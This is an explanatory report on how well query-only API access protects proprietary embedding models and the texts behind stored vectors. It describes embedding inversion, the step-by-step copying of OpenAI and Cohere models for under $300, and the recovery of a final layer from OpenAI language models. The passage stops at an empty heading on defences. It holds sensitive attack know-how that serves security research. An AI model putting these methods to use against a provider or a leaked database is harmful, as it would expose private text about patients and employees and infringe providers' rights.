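# Query-only access to proprietary embedding models: how well it protects the model and the text behind the vectors

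## Embedding models, query-only access and what an attacker may know

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. The list has the same length for every text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look things up in a company's files use these models. OpenAI, Cohere and several other companies sell access to theirs through a query interface (API). The customer sends a text and gets its vector back, while the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on the company's servers. This is called query-only access, or black-box access in most papers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access, also called white-box access, and can inspect the parameters and follow every step of the computation.

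Query-only access might protect both the model and the texts that customers have turned into vectors. Many people assume the texts are protected because a human can't read them from a row of decimals, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026). Whether that assumption is safe depends on how vectors work, who can see them, and what else an attacker has.

### How a search system uses vectors

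The smaller of OpenAI's two current models, text-embedding-3-small, returns 1,536 numbers for a text of any length up to about ten pages, and the larger one returns 3,072, according to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide. What matters about a vector is where it lies relative to other vectors, and the usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the higher it is, the closer the vectors' directions are.

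Suppose a toy model returns only three numbers per text. It gives "The invoice is overdue" the vector (2, 1, 2), "Payment is late" the vector (1, 2, 2) and "The cat is asleep" the vector (2, −2, −1). Each vector has length 3, since its squares add up to 9. The dot product of the first two is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. The dot product of the invoice and cat vectors is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so their cosine is also 0. Doubling every number in a vector would change neither cosine, because cosine ignores length. OpenAI's interface scales every vector to length 1 before returning it, so the cosine of two returned vectors equals their dot product.

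A search system embeds each document once and stores the vectors. It then embeds each query with the same model and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* explains that this is preferable to keyword search because it depends less on exact wording. A search for "late payment" can return an overdue invoice that contains neither word.

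*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) estimates that comparing a query with every stored vector gets slow beyond a few tens of thousands of documents. A vector database avoids this with an index. One common kind groups nearby vectors into buckets in advance and searches only the buckets closest to the query, so it occasionally misses a true nearest match. Many chatbots use such a database for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches the documents closest to the query and adds them to a language model's prompt so that the model can answer from them.

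The query and the documents have to go through the same model. Different embedding models put the same sentence in unrelated places, even when their vectors have the same number of dimensions, so a cosine between vectors from two models means nothing. A customer who switches providers therefore has to embed every document again, and an attacker who obtains vectors will find them hard to interpret without the model that made them or some substitute for it.

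Vector databases also differ in whether they store the source text. Many keep it in the same record as the vector, so a thief who gets in can read it. Others never receive it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted services that answer a search with the index number of the matching document, which the data owner then uses to look up the text locally. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes organisations that keep only vectors to comply with data-minimisation policies. Whether a vector can be turned back into words matters only when the text has been deliberately kept out in this way.

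### Two assets with different owners

Someone who wants to copy the provider's model is likely to be a competitor, or a developer who would rather stop paying per query, and needs only an ordinary account. They send texts, collect the vectors returned and train their own model to produce the same vectors. This is model copying, which papers call extraction, stealing or distillation. Only the provider loses directly.

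The texts behind stored vectors belong to the provider's customers, but they often describe people who are not customers, such as the patient in a clinical note or the employee in an email. The attacker here is someone who has obtained the vectors, whether a thief, an insider, or the company that hosts the database. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) adds that an ordinary search service sees the query vectors as well as the stored ones, so it could learn both what users are looking for and what the documents contain. The embedding provider has no need to reconstruct the text, because customers already sent it the original.

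Standard security vocabulary doesn't cover this second asset well. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) divides privacy attacks on predictive models into those that target the model and those that target the data, but "data" there means training data. A customer's contract that an embedding model has only processed isn't training data, so defences that keep training data from leaking don't protect it.

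OpenAI tells customers that they own their inputs and outputs, including embeddings, and that they may share their embeddings online. That permission leaves open what a stranger could learn from a shared embedding.

### Inversion as a search

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, or facts about it, from its vector. Write f for the embedding model and e for the vector the attacker holds. Morris and colleagues, and later Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, state the task as an optimisation problem:

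$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,e\big)$$

The attacker wants to find the text x, out of all possible texts, whose vector has the highest cosine with e. To score a guess, they send it to the query interface, receive f(x), and compute the cosine on their own machine. This procedure doesn't use the model's parameters.

In the toy model, the attacker holds the vector (2, 1, 2) and doesn't know what text it represents. The guess "The cat is asleep" scores 0. "Payment is late" scores 0.89, so the text is probably about money owed. "The invoice is overdue" scores exactly 1, and the attacker can stop. Morris and colleagues treat a score of exactly 1 as proof that the guess is right, reasoning that two different texts almost never share a vector.

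An attacker cannot try every text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10 to the power of 143 texts that are 32 tokens long. Zhang and colleagues explain that two regularities make the search feasible. Language is predictable, so only a few next words are plausible after any given opening. Embedding models also put similar texts near each other, so a guess that is wrong but close in meaning gets a high score, and the attacker knows to try variants of it. Customers pay for this second regularity, because a model that scattered similar texts at random would be useless for ordinary search, though its vectors would be much harder to turn back into text.

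Full access also gives an attacker gradients, which show how each small change to the input would move the output. An attacker with gradients can calculate which change will raise the cosine, while one limited to queries has to try changes to find out. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes an early inversion attack that used gradients to adjust a dummy embedding until it matched the observed one. Withholding the parameters makes the search less efficient, but the attacker can still measure how close each guess is.

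Two sentences can have very close vectors but share few words, so the text with the highest cosine similarity may not have the original wording. Often this hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has broken into a vector database and wants confidential facts from the documents, which is much easier than recovering them word for word. A paraphrase that reveals a patient's diagnosis, for example, would be enough.

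### The vectors come first

The attacker needs e before any of this can start, and the query interface does not protect e. The interface returns the vector to whoever sent the text, and the customer can then store it anywhere. According to Elaasar and Lopes, it may leak from the vector database, a memory cache, traffic between a company's internal services, or a compromised storage system. Their attacker does not need to break into the embedding model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that access controls on the source text do not protect the vector, so the vector store needs its own permissions.

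In April 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) counted 1,170 databases running Chroma, a popular open-source vector store, that anyone could reach over the internet. Of these, 406 returned data without asking for a login. Chroma leaves authentication off unless the operator turns it on. Most of the open databases held little beyond experiments. They stored their text in readable form, so the survey is evidence that vector stores leak, but not that anyone inverts the vectors. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, names both unauthorised access and inversion in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025). SC Media reported that vector and embedding weaknesses are still in the top ten of OWASP's 2026 list.

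### Levels of access

Given the stolen vectors, attacks differ in what else they require. The table runs from the best-equipped attacker to the worst.

| Level | What the attacker has besides the vectors | Typical situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full access | The embedding model's parameters | The victim used an open-weight model |
| Unlimited queries | Vectors for as many chosen texts as they like | The victim used a commercial model that anyone can buy |
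| Few queries | Vectors for a small number of chosen texts | The provider limits or watches usage, or the attacker wants to stay cheap |
| Leaked pairs, no queries | Some texts together with the vectors the target model gave them | The model is private, and part of a database has leaked along with its text |
| Vectors alone | General knowledge, such as the language of the documents | A dump from an unknown model |

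A text-vector pair is a text and the vector the target model produces for it. An attacker who can query the model can produce such pairs at will, so leaked pairs matter most when the interface is closed. A provider that sells access to its model to the public therefore puts any attacker who can pay on the second row. A company that trains an embedding model for itself and runs it privately avoids this, even if its model is worse.

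Papers usually sort attacks more coarsely, into white-box, black-box and an intermediate gray-box category, but they don't apply these labels consistently. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only a model's output values. It then classes an inversion attack as gray-box because the attacker sees the embeddings, even though embeddings are the model's output values. It is therefore safer to compare attacks by what the attacker has than by their labels.

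In the fourth row, the attacker typically trains a surrogate model to imitate the one they can't reach, and attacks the surrogate instead. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method of this kind that needs only a small number of leaked pairs. The last row is the hardest for the attacker. Raelijohn and colleagues leave it out, writing that all attacks need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already described an attacker with neither in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. This attacker has a dump of vectors from an unidentified model and knows only that the documents are text in, say, English, but can query another embedding model of their choosing.

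Knowing which model made the vectors is a separate advantage, which the attacker is assumed to have in the first three rows. The length of the vectors narrows down the possible models. A list of 1,024 numbers is consistent with Mistral's mistral-embed, for instance, and one of 1,536 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or its older text-embedding-ada-002. Other models share these lengths, so length is only weak evidence.

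### How researchers score a reconstruction

Take the original "the patient was given insulin" and the reconstruction "insulin given the patient was". Four common measures, all usually on a scale of 0 to 100, judge it very differently:

- Exact match is the percentage of reconstructions identical to the original. This one fails. Some evaluations, including Elaasar and Lopes's, ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces.
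- Token F1 measures the overlap in words regardless of order. It combines precision (the share of reconstructed words that are in the original) and recall (the share of original words recovered) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This reconstruction gets 100.
- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "the patient was", three words of five, for a score of 60.
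- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four consecutive words. No run of four matches, so the score is 0.

A high token F1 with a low BLEU usually means that the attacker has recovered the words of a text but not its sentences. For sensitive documents, Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question: whether the reconstruction leaks any information about the original. This test is closer to the harm people worry about, but a reconstruction that gets only the topic right can still count as a leak.

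Altering the vectors to hinder an attacker may also make search worse, so defences need a measure of search quality as well. The usual one is nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results of a search by how many relevant documents they contain and how near the top those documents appear. A relevant document counts 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth, and the total is divided by the score of a perfect ordering.

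## What OpenAI and Cohere withhold about their embedding models, and why

OpenAI and Cohere publish what customers need to know to use their embedding models, but little about how they built them. Neither explains why in its embedding documentation. OpenAI's statements about its language models, both companies' contracts, and researchers' attempts to copy the embedding models suggest the likely reasons.

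### What is public and what is not

OpenAI still sells text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, which it released in January 2024, and the older text-embedding-ada-002. As of mid-November 2026, none of the three was on OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns. Cohere replaces its models more often. It switched off its v2 models in April 2026, according to its *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026). It released the Embed 5 family in September and still sells versions 3 and 4.

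The table compares OpenAI's larger model with Cohere's Embed 5, which comes in Pro and Fast versions. The details come from OpenAI's embedding guide and *text-embedding-3-large* model page, and from Cohere's model list and *Embed 5* launch post.

| | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Cohere Embed 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers per vector | 3,072, or fewer on request | 2,048, or one of five shorter lengths |
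| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Price per million tokens | $0.13 | $0.08 (Fast) |
| Benchmark result | 64.6% on MTEB | Pro had the best average in Cohere's own tests |
| Number of parameters | Not given | About 2.4 billion (Pro) and 1 billion (Fast) |
| The parameters themselves | Withheld | Some customers run the model on their own servers |
| Architecture and backbone | Not given | Not given |
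| Training data | Not given, except that the model knows nothing after September 2021 | Not given |

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is a public collection of tests for embedding models. OpenAI's 64.6% is an average over several kinds of task. On the retrieval tasks alone, the same model has an nDCG@10 score of 55.4.

Customers need the published details to plan their use of the models. They need the vector length to work out how much storage to buy, and the input limit to decide where to cut long documents. If they know the tokenizer, the program that splits a text into tokens, they can calculate the bill in advance. OpenAI's current embedding models use a public one called cl100k_base. OpenAI also names one of its training techniques, Matryoshka representation learning, because customers can make use of it. The technique concentrates the most useful information in the first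 numbers of a vector, so customers can drop the rest. A text-embedding-3-large vector cut to 256 numbers still does better on the MTEB benchmark than a full 1,536-number vector from ada-002.

The missing details would mostly help someone who wanted to rebuild the model. A competitor who knew the training data, the training method and the backbone (the pretrained network that a developer fine-tunes into an embedding model) could try to produce an equivalent model without sending any queries. Cohere's standard contract defines its basic models as trained on "text scraped from the open web", which does little to identify the training data.

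Cohere withholds some details of how its interface works. With embed-english-v3.0, the customer must declare whether a text is a search query, a document to search, or material for classification or clustering. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, could not find out what the model does differently in each case, and assumed that Cohere adds a different instruction to the text. They also suspected from the public tokenizer and the input limit that the backbone was a version of BERT, an open language model from Google.

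Cohere's Embed 5 Pro and Embed 5 Fast place texts in the same space, so a customer can embed documents with Pro and search them with Fast. Cohere has therefore trained Fast, which has 1 billion parameters, to produce vectors compatible with those of Pro, which is more than twice its size. Someone copying a model from outside wants the same compatibility but doesn't have Cohere's access to the original.

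Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* states that the company's paid embedding model is based on Gemini, its main family of language models. OpenAI and Cohere don't name the model families behind theirs. Google's paid model cost $0.20 per million tokens in October 2026, according to *Gemini Embedding 2* by the price tracker Future AGI. That same month, Google released the parameters of a smaller, free model, EmbeddingGemma 2. It then published a technical report on the training strategy, which builds on technology from the paid model, according to Google's *Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report*.

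### Reasons for keeping the models closed

When OpenAI opened its first query interface in June 2020, it said it was selling access instead of releasing parameters because sales helped pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and it could cut off anyone who misused a model. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as the reason for leaving out the model's size, architecture and training data. Both statements are about language models, and some of the reasons apply to embedding models better than others.

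Tamber and colleagues infer that limiting access lets companies keep exclusive control of their models and charge for use. Each customer pays little. At OpenAI's estimate of 800 tokens per page, embedding a million pages costs about $104 with its larger model and $16 with its smaller one. Providers therefore depend on volume and on customers who stay, and a customer who could download the parameters would not need to pay the provider.

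The argument from size is weak for Cohere. At two bytes per parameter, Embed 5 Pro takes up about 5 gigabytes and Embed 5 Fast about 2, so either fits on a gaming PC's graphics card. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its embedding models, so outsiders can't tell whether the argument applies to them. Neither company has published its training costs, but query fees can recover them only as long as nobody else offers the same model for less.

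Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) bars direct competitors from using the interface without Cohere's written consent and forbids everyone else to use it for benchmarking. These terms show that Cohere is concerned about competitors. Cohere does not give this as a reason for withholding its models' parameters, but a company with that concern would probably not release them.

Misuse is the least convincing of OpenAI's reasons here, since an embedding model returns only numbers and can't write a scam email or malicious code. Tamber and colleagues describe one misuse that does apply. Someone with a copy of the model behind a search engine could write passages designed to rank highly for particular queries, test them privately, and then publish them. They argue that withholding the parameters makes this harder, which protects the search results of the provider's customers. The companies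 don't make this argument in their embedding documentation.

Cohere has argued for openness elsewhere. In May 2026 it released the parameters of Command A+, then its most powerful language model. According to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*, the company hoped this would help businesses with transparency, security and dependence on vendors. Dependence on a vendor is arguably worse with embeddings, because replacing the model behind a business's stored vectors takes longer than switching chat models.

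In 2026, OpenAI mistakenly emailed customers that it would retire text-embedding-3-small later that year. One customer wrote in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* that the model was built into its product and that disruption would be serious. OpenAI corrected the mistake. Cohere did retire its v2 models in April, and requests to them now fail. If those models had been open-weight, its customers could have kept running them instead of embedding everything again.

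### Trade secret law

The parameters and the training recipe can qualify as trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Directive 2016/943 has a similar test. Keeping the model on the company's own servers and answering only queries is an obvious way to meet the secrecy requirement. A company that published its parameters would lose that protection for them.

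Trade secret law prohibits only some kinds of copying. The US act treats theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper ways to obtain a secret, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. The EU directive allows anyone to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is public or that they lawfully possess. Someone who copies a model through its query interface looks much more like a reverse engineer than a thief. They also never learn the original parameters, and end up with different ones that behave similarly.

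A provider would probably point to *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 US appeals court decision. The defendants used a bot to collect tens of millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get a single quote, but the court held that taking so many could still misappropriate the secret database behind them. Copying an embedding model also takes a very large number of individually harmless queries. The comparison is imperfect because vectors, unlike the quotes, are not pieces of the secret itself, which here is the model's parameters.

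The EU directive permits a person to test a product only if they are free of any valid legal duty that limits such testing. The terms of use matter because a contract can create that duty, and because a provider can sue for breach of contract without proving that a trade secret exists.

### What the contracts forbid

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from reverse engineering the service, and it defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". It also prohibits them from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products.

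The ban on competing models has an exception for models that "categorize, classify, or organize data (e.g., embeddings or classifiers)", as long as the customer does not distribute them or sell them to third parties. A company could therefore train its own embedding model on vectors from text-embedding-3-large and use it internally. But the exception does not apply to the ban on model extraction, and an internal model that closely imitates OpenAI's might count as extraction. It is unclear from the text how close the imitation would have to be.

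Cohere's April 2025 agreement is stricter. Customers may not use the service or its outputs for "building or training a similar or competitive product or service", even privately. The ban on benchmarking also makes it legally risky for customers to publish independent comparisons, which other customers would want to see before paying for a secret model. Cohere (2026) kept the ban on reverse engineering when it updated its terms in July.

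Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. If an OpenAI customer publishes a large set of texts with their vectors, as OpenAI allows, someone who has never had an OpenAI account could train a model on it without breaching any contract with OpenAI. The customer might be in breach if it published the data for that purpose, but the other person would still have the model.

Little is publicly known about enforcement. The best-known accusation concerns chat models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Disputes over embedding models could easily go unreported, because OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration, which usually happens in private. Either side can still go to court for an order to stop unauthorised use.

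OpenAI and Cohere can also suspend a customer's account, and Cohere reserves the right to monitor usage. These measures work best against someone who is still collecting vectors to copy the model.

A copier might have to pay far more under OpenAI's contract than under Cohere's. OpenAI caps each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but lifts the cap for wilful misconduct, which would presumably include deliberate copying. It can also claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions. Cohere's 2025 agreement has a similar cap with no exception for wilful misconduct, and neither side can claim lost profits. Tamber and colleagues estimated that the vectors for their copy of Cohere's model cost about $68. On a literal reading of such a contract, Cohere could recover no more than that from them. A court might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate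 copying, and it could still order the copier to stop.

### What the secret is worth

By 2024, open-weight models had caught up with proprietary ones on some tests. On the retrieval part of MTEB, OpenAI's model scored 55.4 and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 scored 55.0. Tamber and colleagues point out that an embedding model other researchers had trained from BERT base, a network with about 110 million parameters, scored 55.1.

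Since then the open models have passed OpenAI's. In June 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Embedding with open weights and published results for the retrieval tasks in MTEB's multilingual version, where scores are not comparable with those from 2024:

| Model | Parameters open? | Retrieval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 70.9 |
| Google's Gemini Embedding (experimental version of March 2025) | No | 67.7 |
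| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | Yes | 64.6 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | No | 59.3 |
| Cohere's embed-multilingual-v3.0 | No | 59.2 |

The smallest Qwen model, which runs on a laptop, beat OpenAI's best by more than five points. MTEB's test sets are public, so a developer can tune a model to them, on purpose or not, which may inflate the newer models' scores. The gap is still large, and OpenAI has not released a new embedding model since. Judging by Google's score, OpenAI and Cohere were probably behind because their models were old, not because closed models are worse.

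Both open and proprietary models have continued to improve. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma 2* describes an open model that outperforms others two to twelve times its size. Cohere found that Embed 5 Pro had the highest average score of any model it tested, with its biggest advantages on financial documents, parsed PDFs and pages with many images. Large companies pay to search those kinds of documents, so Cohere may well have something worth keeping secret. OpenAI's secret is worth much less to a competitor, who would do better to start from Qwen3-Embedding than to copy text-embedding-3-large.

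The parameters of text-embedding-3-large would still be useful to someone who holds a stolen database of its vectors, because a better model from another developer can't be used to interpret those vectors.

### Secrecy as protection for customers' text

Neither OpenAI nor Cohere claims, in its embedding documentation or contract, that keeping its model secret protects customers' text. Their privacy promises concern how they handle the text customers send. OpenAI promises not to use that text to improve its services unless the customer agrees, and requires a separate agreement before a customer sends health information protected by US law. Cohere's 2025 agreement gives it broad rights to use customers' data to improve its products and to share some of it with third parties. The agreement also forbids customers to send personal information beyond business contact details without a separate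 arrangement, so a hospital that embedded its clinical notes under the standard contract would breach it.

OpenAI and Cohere pay less attention to protecting the vectors than to protecting the models. OpenAI treats vectors as customer content, so it must keep them confidential while it holds them, but customers are responsible for the copies in their own databases. Cohere's definition of customer data excludes whatever the customer receives from the API. In its guide, OpenAI lets customers share embeddings online without warning them that someone might reconstruct the text.

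When providers connect their choice of access with privacy, they usually do so in favour of open models. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Dua and Schechter Vera (2026) promote Google's open model for "privacy-first use cases". A customer who runs the model on its own computer doesn't have to send its documents to Google or anyone else. Tamber and colleagues list the same benefit among the reasons someone might want to steal a closed model.

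Running an open model protects the text from the provider, but not from a thief who gets into the vector database. If the thief can work out which open model made the vectors, they can download it, parameters included. With a closed model, the provider sees every document, but the thief can only query the model. Which is safer depends on whether the customer is more worried about the provider or the thief, and on how much harder it is to recover the text without the parameters.

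## Copying the OpenAI and Cohere models through their query interfaces

An attacker may be able to use a closed model's vectors to train a substitute for it. Tamber and colleagues trained substitutes for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, the companies' flagship embedding models at the time, for less than $300 per copy.

Researchers had already copied models that turn images into vectors. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied a Google model, OpenAI's CLIP, and a model that Clarifai sold through a paid interface. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) suggested that such models are easy targets because each query reveals more than it would with an ordinary image classifier. An embedding model may return 2,048 numbers, while a classifier returns only a label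 such as "dog" or "cat". They used 200,000 queries to copy a model trained on 1.2 million images. On a test of recognising clothes, the copy was right 90.5% of the time and the original 91.9%.

Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) moved on to text in *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*. To copy an encoder, they needed as few as one query for every 40 examples it had been trained on. But Tamber and colleagues point out that this attacker knew the original's architecture and training data. Raelijohn and colleagues describe a smaller advantage, where the interface might reveal the architecture family and possibly the pretraining data. OpenAI and Cohere publish neither the architecture nor the training data of their models, so anyone copying them has to guess.

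### Training the copy

Tamber and colleagues started from two sizes of BERT, base (110 million parameters) and large (340 million). Their texts were 8.8 million web passages and 809,000 search queries from MS MARCO, a public collection whose passages were retrieved by the search engine Bing. They removed passages that repeated the beginning or end of another and set aside 500,000 texts for choosing the best version of each copy, which left about 8.7 million for training. They embedded these with each provider's model and kept the text-vector pairs.

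Training then consists of giving BERT a text, comparing its vector with the provider's, and adjusting BERT's parameters to bring the two closer. For a batch of n texts, the quantity to minimise is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(t_i,\,s_i)$$

where t is the provider's vector for a text and s is the copy's. It reaches its minimum of −1 when every pair of vectors points in the same direction. Both companies return vectors of length 1, so a vector of length 1 with the right direction is the right vector.

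The copier doesn't need examples of which passage answers which query. Developers normally need many such examples to train a good search model, but the provider has already trained on them, and its vectors reflect that training.

BERT base produces vectors of 768 numbers and BERT large 1,024, while OpenAI's model returns 3,072. To match the lengths, Tamber and colleagues added a final linear layer, a grid of learned weights that turns BERT's output into as many numbers as the provider returns. After training, the copier can remove this layer and search with the shorter vectors, which worked about as well, but has to keep it to compare the copy's vectors with the provider's.

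The researchers also tried a more elaborate training rule, which *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2023) had used on image models. It pulls each of the copy's vectors towards the original model's vector for the same text and pushes it away from the vectors of other texts. With Cohere's vectors for 100,000 texts, this rule averaged 47.1 at best on six search tests, compared with 52.1 for the simple cosine rule.

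The larger copies cost:

| | Copy of OpenAI's model | Copy of Cohere's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectors from the provider | $88 | $68 |
| 268 hours on one rented GPU at $0.74 an hour | $198 | $198 |
| Total | $286 | $266 |

A copy built on BERT base took 104 hours and about $77 of computing, which brings the total cost down to $165 for the OpenAI model and $145 for the Cohere model. These figures leave out the researchers' time and any failed runs. Raising prices would be a weak defence, because if OpenAI charged every customer ten times as much, someone copying its model would pay about $800 more.

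### How good the copies are

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on two groups of search tasks. TREC-DL uses questions about the MS MARCO passages, so it covers material the copies had trained on. BEIR combines 17 collections, most on other subjects, such as biomedical research, finance and news. The scores below are nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100, with the copy embedding both the queries and the passages.

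| | TREC-DL | BEIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere's model | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| Copy of Cohere's model, BERT large | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| Copy of Cohere's model, BERT base | 71.4 | 45.9 |
| OpenAI's model | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy of OpenAI's model, BERT large | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Copy of OpenAI's model, BERT base | 68.6 | 43.5 |

The copies of Cohere's model scored slightly higher than the original on passages they had been trained on, so the higher scores don't make them better models. On the BEIR benchmark, the large copies scored almost six points lower than the originals.

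The shortfall varies by collection. The large copy of Cohere's model lost half a point or less on each of two news collections, but it lost 18 points on FEVER, a test of finding evidence for factual claims, and 15 on ArguAna, a test of finding counterarguments. Five of the 17 collections account for about two-thirds of the total loss. A user might not notice any difference from the original when searching news articles, but would when checking facts.

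A copy is therefore a poor choice for anyone who just wants free search. The open model that other researchers trained from BERT base matched Cohere's on the retrieval part of MTEB, whereas the BERT base copy scored about seven points below Cohere's on BEIR. The advantage of a copy is that its vectors can be compared with the original's.

Tamber and colleagues embedded the passages with the original model and only the queries with the copy. In this setup, the large copy of Cohere's model scored 51.9 on BEIR, less than a point below the original, and the large copy of OpenAI's scored 47.4, about five points below. They present this as a way for customers to search an existing collection faster and more privately. It would work just as well for a thief with a stolen database of Cohere vectors. Without sending Cohere the query, the thief could embed "employee dismissed for harassment" with the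 copy and check whether any stored vector lies close to it.

### Copying with fewer queries

The full copies needed vectors for millions of texts, and Raelijohn and colleagues note that this attack assumes unrestricted access to the interface. Much smaller numbers go a long way, though. These are the TREC-DL scores of BERT base copies:

| Text-vector pairs | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
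| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| The original model | 71.1 | 71.7 |

At the same prices, vectors for 100,000 texts would cost about $1, and the six hours of training another $4.44. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop a customer from embedding a modest document archive. The figures somewhat overstate how well the small copies perform, because TREC-DL is the easier of the two groups.

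A copier can also train one model on vectors from several providers. Tamber and colleagues concatenated the Cohere and OpenAI vectors for each text and trained a BERT large model to reproduce the result. This copy averaged 57.7 on six tests, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI's alone. The original Cohere and OpenAI models averaged 59.1 and 60.2.

### Does hiding the design help?

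Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. A copy of Cohere's model trained on 100,000 pairs was better than a copy of OpenAI's trained on 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect this is because Cohere built its model from a version of BERT, as its public tokenizer suggests, so the copy started from a similar network. They advise providers to choose a backbone that outsiders can't guess and to avoid publishing details that reveal it. They also note that Cohere had published its own vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR, which helps researchers but also gives copiers free training data.

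The evidence for this advice is weak, because it comes from two models that differ in other ways. OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for Cohere's. A BERT large copy builds all 3,072 from 1,024 numbers, so it can't reproduce variation in OpenAI's vectors beyond about 1,024 independent directions. This could explain some of the gap even if the backbones didn't matter. Copying both models from a second, unrelated backbone would help separate the two explanations.

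Experiments on images in *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that a copy can imitate the original without sharing its architecture, as long as the copy's network is complex enough. A copier today can choose from open networks far more capable than BERT.

Hiding the tokenizer would also inconvenience customers, who rely on it being public. A public tokenizer helps a copier only if it leads to a network they can download. OpenAI's embedding models also use a public tokenizer, but they share it with OpenAI's closed language models, so it doesn't help a copier find a starting point. Using a closed backbone probably protects a provider more than hiding the tokenizer does, but few companies have one.

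### Recovering the actual parameters

Tamber and colleagues' copies behave like the originals but have entirely different parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the actual parameters of OpenAI's language models, which predict the next token of a text.

A language model produces an internal vector and multiplies it by a grid of weights to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the internal vector has perhaps 2,000 numbers. If the vector had two numbers and the vocabulary five tokens, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, so an outsider who collected a few lists could work out the vector's length. With enough lists, they could also recover the weights of this final layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

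OpenAI's interface didn't return every token's score, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens and reported the log-probabilities of the top five. By raising four tokens at a time above the rest, Carlini and colleagues could work out all the scores. For about $1, they found that ada's internal vector had 1,024 numbers, and for about $4 they recovered its final layer. The same steps cost $2 and $12 for the larger babbage. They estimated that extracting the final layers of two versions of GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they found for GPT-3.5's internal vectors and asked them not to publish those sizes.

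Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for the extraction and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. They could do this because the attack relied on optional features, mainly the ability to adjust token scores. An embedding provider can't prevent imitation in the same way, because the copier uses only the vector, which is what the customer pays for.

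Exact recovery is also much more limited. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than the final layer, and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. Their method requires the output to be longer than the internal vector it is computed from, which is usually not the case for embedding models. It would work on Tamber and colleagues' copy of OpenAI's model, which computes its 3,072-number output from a 1,024-number internal vector.

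### Altering the vectors or spotting the copier

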